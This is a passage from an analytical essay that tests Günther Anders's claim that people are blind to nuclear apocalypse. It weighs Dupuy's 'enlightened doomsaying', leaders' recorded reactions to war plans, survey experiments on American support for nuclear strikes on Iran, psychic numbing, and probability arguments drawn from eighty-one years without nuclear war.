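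Noah is trying to get around the Promethean gap with his performance. In the theses, Anders calls an event "supraliminal" when it is too large to provoke any reaction, just as a very faint sound is too quiet to be heard. The death of everyone is supraliminal, but the crowd knows what it is to lose a child. By dressing in mourning for one death, Noah gives them a feeling they are capable of. Most of the crowd is amused, however, and the fable mentions only two people who come to help.

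A warning that proves false because people heed it is a self-defeating prophecy. Dupuy's example is the traffic report, which reduces the congestion it warns about by keeping drivers off the most congested roads. He thinks people will laugh at a prophet of doom if the disaster does not happen, and that nobody will thank him if it does. Some may even blame him for it. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, a friend of Anders, who thought it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards: "To have been wrong may have been their merit."

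Jonas was careful to write "may". Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. Crediting the warning requires evidence that the disaster was likely without it, that people with some influence heard it, and that what they then did reduced the danger. Wittner's history of the antinuclear movement provides some of this evidence for protest in general, but much less for Anders, since the leaders whose decisions it describes were reacting to crowds and opinion polls rather than to him.

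### Dupuy's fate and accident

Anders wanted people to act to prevent the catastrophe. Dupuy asks how they can take it seriously enough to act. He observes that people can know something with certainty and still be unable to believe it. If they regard nuclear war as merely possible, they can also suppose that it may not happen, and they have too little motive to prevent it. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, Dupuy therefore proposes that we regard the catastrophe as bound to happen, so that we will want to postpone it, perhaps for ever. He calls this enlightened doomsaying.

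Dupuy's argument requires an unusual idea of time. We usually think of the future as branching, so a disaster that someone prevents was still a real possibility, and the person who warned of it was describing one of the branches. In what Dupuy calls projected time, the future is as fixed as the past, and we imagine ourselves looking back on the disaster as Noah does. This seems to make prevention impossible, because nobody can stop a war that is fixed.

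Dupuy answers by treating nuclear war as a fate that needs an accident to bring it about. Oedipus, for example, was fated to kill his father, but did so in a chance encounter at a crossroads. As long as the accident does not happen, the war stays in the future.

Dupuy uses this idea to explain nuclear deterrence, which he thinks standard theories cannot do. He points out that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, and that deterrence has to succeed every time, whereas criminal law persuades people by punishing those who break it. He turns instead to the philosophers Gregory Kavka and David Lewis, who held that nuclear arsenals deter by existing, whatever their owners intend or announce.

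Nuclear weapons deter only leaders who believe the weapons might be used. Dupuy therefore regards near misses as what made deterrence work, not as failures of it. McNamara said of the Cold War that "we lucked out". Dupuy agrees, but adds that this "repeated flirting with apocalypse" is what saved humanity, since it kept the danger believable. In his view, leaders have to stay close enough to nuclear war to remember the danger without coming so close that it destroys them.

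The Cuban missile crisis fits this account well, because both governments changed their policies after the fright. But a near miss can frighten only the people who know about it, and Kennedy's advisers did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments also suggest that a narrow escape often leaves people more confident. The theory also has the awkward implication that engineers weaken the peace when they make warning systems more reliable, because they make near misses rarer.

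Dupuy's advice to assume the worst is also dangerous for some people to follow. He writes that we must treat every alert from an early warning system as though it were true. This might encourage a citizen to campaign for disarmament, but in 1983 it would have led the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov to report a false alarm as an American attack.

Dupuy also gives no good reason for expecting luck to run out. He writes that luck will one day grow tired of the coin always coming up heads, not least because tails should have come up long ago. But earlier tosses of a fair coin don't affect later ones, so tails is never overdue. If anything, a long run of heads is a reason to suspect that the coin favours heads.

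In his reply to Tertrais in Inference, Dupuy argued that a leader who carries out a suicidal threat after it has failed to deter is really mad, not just playing the madman. He holds that the decision to retaliate has to remain indeterminate, with retaliating and giving in combined in a "superposition of states". He believes this makes deterrence rational in theory, but also makes merely possessing nuclear weapons a moral abomination. He campaigns for France to give up its own.

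He also claimed William Perry as a convert, because Perry had told an interviewer that realistic scenarios of nuclear war were a way of averting doom. But Perry was defending vivid description, which Anders had also wanted, and one can describe a nuclear war vividly without believing that it is fixed in the future.

Simonelli raised a more practical objection in a letter to Inference (2018). He thought Noah's strategy was too abstract and idealistic even in the 1970s, since it assumed a change in people's conscience would be enough to change the world, and Anders knew it might not be. Dupuy's reply praised Simonelli's book but did not address the point. The fable makes the task look easier than it is, because anyone can help build an ark, whereas only governments can dismantle warheads.

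### Whether survival counts for or against him

If the absence of nuclear war is not evidence against the diagnosis of apocalypse blindness, it is not evidence for it either. Someone who thinks that blind and clear-sighted societies were equally likely to survive learns nothing from our survival about whether we are blind.

Anders cannot claim even that neutrality. He thought that blindness weakens inhibitions, so a nuclear war would have been some evidence that he was right, and the absence of war must be some evidence that he was wrong. Suppose a reader in 1959 gave the diagnosis a 50 percent chance of being true and would have raised this to 80 percent after a nuclear war. If she put the chance of war at 40 percent, its absence should lower her confidence to (0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8) / 0.6, or 30 percent. If she put it at 10 percent, her confidence should fall only to about 47 percent. Anders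 can limit this drop by saying that war was never very likely, but then he has to give up the "intense probability" of his theses.

This reasoning does not undermine Anders's claim that survival is only a reprieve, because the claim depends on the existence of blueprints for the bomb, not on anyone's state of mind. A society that pictured nuclear war perfectly would still know how to build the bomb, so it would still be living in what Anders called the time of the end.

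For the same reason, surviving by luck would not prove, on Anders's own terms, that people were blind to the danger. A lucky escape confirms that the danger was real, but he thought it would remain even if everyone could see it. He also didn't judge people by how things turned out, since he gave the Americans no credit for holding back while they alone had the bomb.

Crediting luck for survival is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Anders's warnings worked. If a delay in a submarine's hatch prevented a nuclear war in October 1962, then marches and manifestos did not prevent that war, though someone could still credit protest for a later decision.

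### Whether the blindness was incurable

Anders never said that people were incurably blind, so his diagnosis would be consistent with warnings having helped to prevent a war. In 1957 he called the limit on our imagination "allegedly unbreakable" and told his readers to break through it. Two years later he was less hopeful, writing that attempts to enlarge our capacity for fear would fail again and again and might make no progress at all. He still wanted people to keep trying, because he thought each failure would make them warier of starting anything whose effects they could not adequately fear.

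The fear Anders asked for in 1959 was more practical than the continual alarm he had described in *Dissent*. He wanted it to drive people into the streets rather than under the bed. He also wanted them to feel it for everyone, including generations not yet born, and rewrote the biblical commandment to love your neighbour as "frighten your neighbour as yourself".

In a later essay, *Language and End Time*, Anders asked whether any language could make us fully comprehend a man-made apocalypse, and rejected both philosophical jargon and the supposedly objective language of nuclear science. By 1986 he seems to have given up on the people in command. He described them as "men without imagination" and emotionally illiterate. He thought it naive to try to change them with flowers, hunger strikes or human chains, and believed others would have to curtail their power. Costello's study traces his thinking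 up to his eventual endorsement of violence.

So a successful warning would not contradict Anders, but it would limit what he could still claim. He could say that some people had since learned to see the danger, or that they heeded the warnings without ever picturing a nuclear war, as a driver avoids a traffic jam after hearing about it on the radio. In the second case, the Promethean gap would be as wide as before, but it would no longer be a strong reason to expect disaster, since people can respond to a danger they cannot imagine.

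## What leaders, planners and publics grasped about nuclear war

Evidence of what people understood and felt about nuclear war tests the diagnosis of apocalypse blindness more directly than the absence of such a war does. Several leaders left accounts of how they reacted to briefings on nuclear war, planners left their calculations, and since 2010 researchers have tested in experiments which nuclear strikes citizens would support.

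A person can know how many people a war would kill without feeling the horror of it, or can feel the horror and still do nothing. Anders accepted that people had the knowledge but denied that they had the feeling, so leaders are evidence against him only if the estimates horrified them, and stronger evidence if the horror changed a decision.

### What leaders felt and what they did next

On 25 July 1945 Truman wrote in his diary that he had told his secretary of war to use the atomic bomb on soldiers and sailors, not on women and children. Less than two weeks later an American crew dropped it on the centre of Hiroshima. When he halted the atomic attacks after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet he did not like killing "all those kids", according to the diary of Henry Wallace, his secretary of commerce. In 1948 he told David Lilienthal, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the bomb was not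 a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

Dupuy's review of Ellsberg's memoir in Inference cites the historians Gar Alperovitz and Barton Bernstein as agreeing with Ellsberg that Truman did not reflect morally before deciding to use the atomic bomb. American bombers had already killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiary bombs on a single night in March 1945, so burning a city was no longer new. Truman's diary suggests a slightly different failure, in which he did think of the women and children but then told himself that the bomb would hit somebody else. This fits Anders's claim that people cannot picture such a deed beforehand, but it also shows a president learning afterwards. He still approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting.

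Khrushchev told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that he could not sleep for several days after he became party leader in 1953 and learned the facts about nuclear weapons. He slept again once he had convinced himself that nobody could ever use them. Khrushchev had reasons to appear peaceable to a foreign journalist, but if the story is true, he was not numb to the danger. His belief that the weapons would never be used may also have made him bolder, because it made bluffing seem less risky. His government hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France during the Suez crisis of 1956, and six years later he sent missiles to Cuba.

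American presidents were similarly shocked when they learned what their own war plan involved. In 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to study the first plan that combined all American nuclear forces. Eisenhower told an aide that the report frightened the devil out of him, yet his administration approved the plan before he left office. After one of his briefings on general nuclear war in the summer and autumn of 1961, Kennedy remarked to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race." That September, during the Berlin crisis, he also asked his generals whether an American first strike could take the Soviet Union by surprise.

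In 1969 Nixon learned that the only practical way to retaliate for a Soviet nuclear attack would kill tens of millions of people within hours. He was appalled, and Kissinger reportedly asked how anyone could "rationally" decide to kill eighty million people. Both men wanted smaller options, and in 1974 Nixon signed a policy that called for them. But their horror evidently did not keep them from considering nuclear strikes that would kill far fewer people, since in the autumn of 1969 Kissinger was also preparing Operation Duck Hook, the attack on North Vietnam that might have included such strikes.

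Reagan left the clearest record of a feeling. On 10 October 1983 he watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. American missiles began arriving in West Germany the next month as planned. The following January he gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, and in 1986 he and Gorbachev talked seriously about abolishing nuclear weapons. The film explains little of this, since Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and Gorbachev's arrival changed what was possible. Still, a story about one town affected him enough that he recorded it, and Anders's Noah relied on the same kind of effect when he dressed in mourning for a single death.

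These anecdotes are not a fair sample, because advisers remember the president who was disgusted by a briefing and forget the one who listened politely, and politicians like posterity to think them humane. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Anders's view that the president grasps the apocalypse no better than the miner. A lower standard is whether thinking about the victims changed a president's decisions. Truman met it when he halted the bombing, and Kennedy and Nixon met it in part when they asked for ways to kill fewer people. Eisenhower felt the fear but let the plan go ahead. The feeling usually followed an unusual encounter with the facts and then faded, so Anders's critics can cite those moments as evidence against him, but the long intervals between them fit his view.

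Most of these leaders also remembered hearing the news of Hiroshima. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) argues that as first-hand memory of the two bombings fades, images of the destruction come to mind less readily and restrain people less. She worries most about rulers who answer to few institutions and surround themselves with loyalists, because nobody near them will point out what they have overlooked. Her argument gives reason for concern, but it does not show how any particular ruler thinks, and the private reactions of today's leaders will mostly stay secret for decades.

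### The war plan of 1961

The staff who wrote the plans worked with casualty estimates every day. In the spring of 1961, Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, helping the Pentagon revise its guidance for nuclear war. He drafted a question in Kennedy's name asking the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plan. In *The Doomsday Machine* he recalls that the answer came quickly, as a graph that started at 275 million and rose to 325 million over six months as fallout killed more people. Further questions produced estimates for Eastern Europe, for neutral countries near the Soviet border and, depending on the wind, for America's own allies in Western Europe, which brought the total to about 600 million.

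Dupuy writes that figures like this are too large to provoke fear, revulsion or pity. Ellsberg is a counterexample, because the graph horrified him and he spent much of his life trying to make others feel the same. He described the total as a hundred Holocausts, which expresses a number nobody can picture in terms of a crime people already mourn.

Ellsberg's account of an earlier jump in the estimates supports Anders better. He found that the military's estimate of deaths from an American first strike had risen tenfold within a single year in the 1950s, to more than 200 million in the Soviet bloc alone. The strategy and the targets had not changed, but the air force had replaced its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs that killed ten times as many people. Nobody had decided, as Ellsberg first wondered, that killing tens of millions of Russians was not enough to deter the rest. This closely fits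 Anders's prediction that an act split among enough offices would end up having no author.

Some officers did object. The combined plan that commanders presented to senior officials in December 1960 provided for attacks on China even in a war that China had not joined. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said that a plan that killed so many Chinese when it might not even be their war was not a good plan. John Rubel, a Pentagon official, recalled that nobody else at the meeting spoke against it. Shoup's objection is evidence that a professional soldier with the same training and information as the others in the room could see what was wrong, though their silence suggests that this was rare.

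### The missing fires

The estimate of 600 million left out deaths from fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden showed that American planners had also left fire out of their damage calculations for roughly half a century. They chose the number of warheads based on how far each weapon's blast would knock down buildings. A large nuclear explosion over a city also starts fires across a wide area, which can merge and draw in air until nobody inside can survive. For many weapons and targets, such a fire would destroy a much larger area than the blast.

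Planners usually answered that nobody could predict fire damage because it depends on weather and on what there is to burn. Eden thought that planners could predict blast but not fire because of the air force's priorities, not because of physics. Air force officers of the 1940s wanted to hit particular factories and installations, so they built up expertise, data and formulas for blast. No comparable office or budget supported work on fire. Later planners inherited the formulas and assumed that fire was inherently unpredictable, when it was their organisation that lacked the knowledge to predict it. Physicists did eventually develop usable predictions of fire damage, but the government decided in the early 1990s not to adopt them.

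This happened in the United States, whose bombers had burned Tokyo and whose fire experts had helped plan such raids. The consequences were practical as well as moral, because planners who underestimated the damage each warhead would do asked for more warheads.

Eden's finding fits Anders's picture of conscientious specialists who each do one step correctly, but it conflicts with his assumption that people already knew what an atomic war would bring. Some of what looks like a failure of imagination was ignorance. The planners' methods left out some of the effects, and better methods could have corrected this without anyone having to feel more. Nobody in 1961 could have counted deaths from the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, because scientists did not describe that danger until the early 1980s.

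### Whether later plans were any different

Tertrais, in his reply to Dupuy in Inference, objects that Ellsberg's knowledge of nuclear policy dates from the 1960s. In 1969 three of the five American options for a strategic nuclear strike were still pre-emptive, meaning that American forces would strike as soon as an enemy seemed about to attack. In the policy Nixon signed in 1974, the ability to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces ranked only third among the capabilities the military was to have. In 1977 Carter directed commanders to try first to control escalation, and to try to limit the damage by other means only if that failed. In 1981 Reagan directed that bombers could take off on warning of an attack because their crews could still turn back, but that the country should not rely on launching missiles on warning because they could not be recalled.

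Soviet planning moved in the same direction. Former Soviet officials said in interviews after the Cold War that their political leaders had never discussed launching a first strike, and by the mid-1980s Soviet plans no longer included that option. The Clinton administration later said it had removed every reference to prevailing in a nuclear war from the president's guidance.

Tertrais is right that the 1961 plan does not represent everything that came after it. Planners who understood nothing would hardly have kept revising their work for thirty years. But the reasons in his documents are mostly strategic. American forces could no longer hope to disarm the Soviet Union, so attacking first no longer made sense, and controlling escalation was one of the few ways left to protect American cities. Tertrais does mention that a force able to disarm the enemy completely looked "potentially too costly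 in human terms", but he mentions its effect on the budget first. The revisions are good evidence that planners could learn, but only weak evidence that they did so because they thought about the victims.

### What Americans say they would support

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave American survey respondents a fictional news story in which terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the United States could destroy the site with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Most opponents seemed to be motivated by prudence rather than sympathy for the victims, since they worried that an American strike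 would set a precedent and that other states would then use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino recreated the 1945 choice between invading and dropping the bomb. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that approval of the atomic bombings had fallen to 46 percent by 2015. Sagan and Valentino suspected that people found it easy to disapprove when they did not have to face that choice. In July 2015 they surveyed a representative sample of 780 American adults. Respondents read that Iran had attacked an American warship, that a war had followed and that taking Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative was to bomb an Iranian city in the hope of shocking the government into surrender. Some respondents read that a nuclear strike would kill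 100,000 civilians, some that it would kill 2 million, and others that conventional bombing would kill 100,000.

In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restate their finding that 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people to a ground war, while 67 percent preferred a conventional strike to the ground war. When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million people, 52.3 percent chose the ground war, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians*. The higher figure that made headlines, about 60 percent, measured how many would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million. Some of them would have preferred to continue the ground war but would have supported a president who ordered the nuclear strike.

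Support varied with party, age and views on the death penalty. Among Republicans, 69.5 percent backed the air strikes, compared with 48.4 percent among Democrats. People over 60 were much more likely to back them than younger people, and supporters of the death penalty were more than twice as likely as opponents. Many respondents who favoured the nuclear strike said that Iranian civilians shared the blame because they had not overthrown their government.

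Another version offered a way to end the war without an invasion or a bomb, by letting Iran's supreme leader keep a religious position without political power. More than 40 percent still preferred the nuclear strike. A writer for War on the Rocks saw this as a hunger for vengeance, and it is difficult to explain as concern for soldiers. These respondents felt a good deal of anger and a good deal of sympathy for American troops, but very little for the people who would be bombed. Their feelings were more lopsided than the general calm that Anders described.

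American opinion has changed somewhat since 1945. In a poll that autumn, nearly a quarter of Americans wished their country had quickly used many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender, and only about 5 percent opposed using any. When Sagan and Valentino repeated the question in 2015, 2.9 percent wanted many more bombs and 14.4 percent wanted none. The enthusiasm for destruction has mostly gone, but it is still uncommon for Americans to oppose any use of the bomb when they are asked about that war.

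### The critics' replication

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery suspected that the Iran experiment's questions had produced its answers. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), they repeated part of the experiment with 2,500 Americans, asking about bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians. When respondents had to lean one way or the other, 57 percent leaned towards the strike. Among others who could write down what they would do as president, only 34 percent chose it. Nearly half of this second group rejected both options and proposed to negotiate, withdraw or bomb only military targets, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*.

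Support for the strike also fell, to 46 percent, among people who had first considered whether it is wrong to attack civilians, whatever they answered. About 80 percent of those asked about the law knew that such attacks are illegal. Of those who knew, 45 percent chose the strike, compared with 72 percent of those who got the law wrong. Respondents who read the bombing scenario before being asked about the law were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal, according to UMass Amherst.

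Carpenter and Montgomery object persuasively to the forced choice, since real presidents can negotiate. But a third of respondents still proposed killing 100,000 civilians when they were free to propose anything, which is troubling. Their experiment is also better evidence about attitudes to bombing cities than about attitudes to nuclear weapons, because the bombing in it was conventional. Its most useful finding for the dispute over Anders is that asking one question about right and wrong moved opinion by about ten points, which would not have happened if people could not respond at all to the thought of the victims.

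Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public opinion between rearmament and crisis of the nuclear taboo*, draw on an Italian survey to suggest that ordinary polls and scenarios both produce genuine results. They think polls record considered opinions in the abstract, while scenarios bring out emotional attitudes. In the scenarios, people's feelings for their own soldiers push them towards using the bomb. One might expect the opposite from Anders, who thought that too little emotion made nuclear war likely.

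### The newest experiment

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which the psychologist Paul Slovic worked on, reports the largest recent version of the Iran scenario. In autumn 2024 the researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults in fourteen groups. Two groups read about political tension at home and saw no figure for troop deaths. For the others, the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000. As before, the nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians.

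| Survey | Choice | Share for the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20,000 soldiers or 100,000 civilians, nuclear | 56% |
| 2015 | 20,000 soldiers or 2 million civilians, nuclear | 48% |
| 2015 | 20,000 soldiers or 100,000 civilians, conventional | 67% |
| Critics' replication | 20,000 soldiers or 100,000 civilians, forced choice | 57% |
| Critics' replication | The same story, free answer | 34% |
| 2024 | No troop deaths mentioned, 100,000 civilians, nuclear | 14% |
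| 2024 | No troop deaths mentioned, 2 million civilians, nuclear | 15% |
| 2024 | 40,000 soldiers or 100,000 civilians, nuclear | 50% |
| 2024 | 40,000 soldiers or 2 million civilians, nuclear | 36% |

Support was lower than in 2015. Even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, only half of respondents backed the smaller strike. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 participants came from a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and they were better educated than the country as a whole. Across all the groups, around 70 percent preferred to continue the ground war, many of them because they thought it wrong to kill civilians or feared the consequences of a nuclear strike. This majority is fair evidence for the view that people understand the danger.

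The minority's answers seem to fit Anders's diagnosis better. When the ground war would kill only 100 soldiers, more than 20 percent still preferred a nuclear strike, even one that would kill 20,000 civilians for every soldier it saved. That share rose above 40 percent among respondents who held at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer. Punitiveness explained most of the gap between the parties. Highly punitive Democrats and Republicans backed the smaller strike at nearly the same rate, about 47 percent.

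Women supported the strikes more than men did whenever the story gave a number of soldiers who would die, and less than men did when it gave none. Slovic told Scientific American that as troop losses rose, even women with few punitive attitudes chose the bomb more often than men with similar attitudes. In their comments, women said they felt more protective of the troops. Care for some people made these respondents more willing to kill many others, so stronger feeling does not necessarily mean better understanding.

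### Whether public opinion matters to those in command

Public opinion may affect the people who order nuclear strikes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which public support made British members of parliament and American and British government employees significantly readier to endorse using nuclear weapons first against an enemy that had none. Sagan and Valentino had warned that the public was unlikely to restrain a president who wanted to use the bomb, and this experiment suggests that public support might also encourage such a president.

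In most of this research, Americans imagine a war against a weaker country that doesn't put their own cities at risk. It is therefore a good test of sympathy for foreign victims, but a poor test of whether people grasp a war that could end humanity. According to Peace Research Center Prague, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed a representative sample of Russians after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found that opinion on using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable through years of official threats.

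### Why two million deaths feel like a hundred thousand

Averaged over the groups in the 2024 survey, 31.6 percent supported killing 100,000 civilians and 27.6 percent supported killing 2 million. Support fell by four points when the death toll was twenty times higher. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, and he had studied it long before he turned to nuclear weapons. In a 1997 study he wrote with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, participants judging aid to Rwandan refugees valued saving 4,500 lives more in a camp of 11,000 people than in a camp of 250,000.

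As a simple model of this pattern, suppose that feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Then 2 million deaths feel about four and a half times as bad as 100,000, because the square root of 20 is about 4.5. The model also implies that preventing the last deaths brings the most relief. Reducing deaths from 8,000 to zero lowers the feeling by √8,000, or about 89 units, whereas reducing them from 20,000 to 12,000 lowers it by only √20,000 − √12,000, or about 32, although both save 8,000 lives. The study included two groups to test this prediction. As predicted, support for the bomb was lower when it would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would prevent all 8,000. Respondents may also have had a sensible reason for the difference, since a strike after which no more soldiers die sounds like the end of the war.

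Anders put the limits of feeling much lower. He thought that people could mourn one death at most, and a famous experiment seemed to support him. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007) that people who had just earned five dollars gave $2.38 on average after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43, as though the statistics had weakened the effect of Rokia's story. But when Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about a thousand participants, they found no such effect. The idea that one victim moves people more than a million is therefore much less secure than it seemed. The nuclear surveys themselves do support the finding that 2 million deaths move people little more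 than 100,000 do.

People may also suppress feelings they are capable of having. In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne showed participants either one child refugee from Darfur or eight. Participants felt less for the eight than for the one only if they expected to be asked to donate. Cameron and Payne concluded that people suppress their compassion when they expect to have to give something up because of it. Anders had noticed something similar in people who insist that they already know about the danger. If he was right about them, part of the blindness is a choice, and a fixed limit on human feeling explains less of it than he usually claimed.

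The 2024 respondents could tell the two strikes apart when they saw them together. Later in the survey, everyone chose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6 percent to 5.1 percent. But support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40 percent, because 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians. One of them found it "kind of like a bargain", but hated thinking this way.

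This makes the smaller options that Nixon and Kissinger wanted look worse. They asked for these options because the existing plan appalled them, but a president who sees a limited strike listed beside a massive one may find the limited strike easier to order. The researchers warn that advisers could unintentionally steer a decision this way.

Other experiments have found people less numb. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin varied the weapon, its chance of success and the expected civilian deaths. American respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to work, which suggests concern for victims. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that they also judged some weapons more harshly than others that would do the same harm. This suggests a rule about types of weapon, like the one State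 Department planners applied to Samuel Cohen's designs.

Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells tested Anders's remedy more directly, though they did not set out to. They argued that without vivid information about the consequences, the public cannot imagine what a leader's decision to launch a nuclear strike would mean. Americans who learned about the specific harm were less willing to support using the weapons, according to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*. Describing a nuclear strike to people who approve of one can thus change their minds, though the finding covers only the time they took to complete a questionnaire.

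## How much eighty-one years without nuclear war can show

Diaries and surveys are evidence of what people felt about nuclear war. How much the peace itself adds depends on how likely a nuclear war was in any given year. If the annual risk is *p* and never changes, the chance of getting through *n* years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 81 years from August 1945 to August 2026, the results are:

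| Annual risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 85% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the peace since Nagasaki would be only slightly less likely than heads on a coin toss. Researchers conventionally reject a hypothesis if the observed result would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring under it. By that standard, the record rules out only a constant annual risk above about 3.6 percent, at which the average wait for a nuclear war would be 28 years. Ruling out a 1 percent risk would take 298 years without nuclear war, until 2243.

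This test shows which risks would make the record surprising, but not how probable each risk is. Estimating that requires an assumption about the risk before looking at the record. A rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace starts by treating every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. After *n* years without war, it puts the chance of war in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), which is now 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. But hardly anyone in 1945 would have found an annual risk of 90 percent as plausible as one of 1 percent. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very low and very high risks, gives an estimate of 0.6 percent. Eighty-one years is too short a record to make the two estimates agree.

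### What the peace says about blindness

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that people understood the danger of nuclear war and that they were blind to it. She puts the annual risk of war at 0.2 percent if they understood and 1 percent if they were blind. The chance of eighty-one years without nuclear war is then 85 percent if they understood and 44 percent if they were blind. Survival therefore favours understanding by about 1.9 to 1, and her confidence in it should rise from 50 to 66 percent. If blindness meant an annual risk of 3 percent, the ratio would be about 10 to 1, and her confidence should rise to 91 percent. If it meant 0.5 percent, the ratio would be only 1.3 to 1, and she would have learned very little.

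Anders never said what annual risk of nuclear war his diagnosis implies, so anyone who uses the argument from survival against him has to choose a number for him, and the verdict largely depends on that choice. The argument is strong against a risk of 3 percent a year but weak against 1 percent, which few people would call safe.

The calculation also treats all blind societies alike, but Waltz's case for deterrence gives a reason to distinguish between them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that people understood the danger, a 25 percent chance that leaders were blind to it but restrained by fear of retaliation, and a 25 percent chance that leaders were blind and unrestrained. She puts the annual risk of nuclear war at 3 percent if leaders were unrestrained and 0.2 percent otherwise. After 81 years without nuclear war, she should raise the chance of understanding to 65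 percent and the chance of blindness restrained by fear to 32 percent, and lower the chance of unrestrained blindness to 3 percent. On these assumptions, the peace is good evidence that something restrained people, but no evidence about whether it was understanding or fear of retaliation.

### Counting near misses instead of years

Someone who credits luck might prefer to count dangerous moments. Lewis and colleagues listed thirteen near misses between 1962 and 2002. If each had a 10 percent chance of escalating to nuclear war, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all thirteen was 0.9¹³, or about 25 percent. A constant annual risk of about 1.7 percent over 81 years gives the same chance. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent. The chance of avoiding war would be about 88 percent if each near miss had a 1 percent chance of escalating, and only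 about 1 percent if each had a 30 percent chance.

The thirteen incidents also differed greatly in how many safeguards were left, so it makes little sense to assign them all the same risk. Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, as Bunn (2026) notes in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. If the four incidents from that crisis and the weeks after it together carried that risk, and the other nine carried 1 percent each, the chance of surviving all thirteen was about 61 percent, and most of the danger came from 1962.

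A long list of near misses is also evidence that near misses seldom escalate. Suppose a historian considers it equally likely that the chance of escalation was 1 percent or 19 percent per incident. The average is 10 percent, but the chance of surviving all thirteen incidents is 47 percent, compared with 25 percent if the risk were known to be 10 percent each time, because survival was likely if the lower figure is right. Once he learns that none of the thirteen led to war, he should consider the lower figure about fourteen times as likely as the higher one. Pelopidas could reply that the historian should look at how each incident ended instead of inferring its danger from the outcome. That is good advice where the archives are open, but where they are closed, the outcomes are part of the evidence, and they count somewhat against the view that every incident nearly ended in war.

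### Why the risk was not constant

The formula for survival assumes that 1962 was no more dangerous than 1994. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, writes that the annual risk certainly dropped after 1990, when tension between Washington and Moscow eased, and may well have risen again since. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed nuclear weapons specialists for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert would triple their estimate of the risk of nuclear catastrophe if Russian and American forces fought each other, and would roughly double it if China invaded Taiwan.

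The chance of having survived depends mostly on the total risk over the years, and little on how that risk varied from year to year. The variation matters much more for the future. If the risk was one in three in 1962 and 0.1 percent in each of the other eighty years, the chance of surviving the whole period was 62 percent, about the same as with a constant risk of 0.6 percent a year. But 0.6 percent is six times too high for the quiet years and more than fifty times too low for 1962. A long run of quiet years is weak evidence about how a crisis on that scale would end, and there have been very few such crises.

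The years are not independent either. A hostile relationship lasts for years and makes false alarms and bad decisions more likely, so dangerous years cluster. People also respond to past events. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline after the Cuban crisis, which presumably made later crises less dangerous. Williams and colleagues asked participants how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change the risk of a catastrophe. Roughly 15 percent lowered their forecasts, some because they thought such an accident might shock governments into taking more care.

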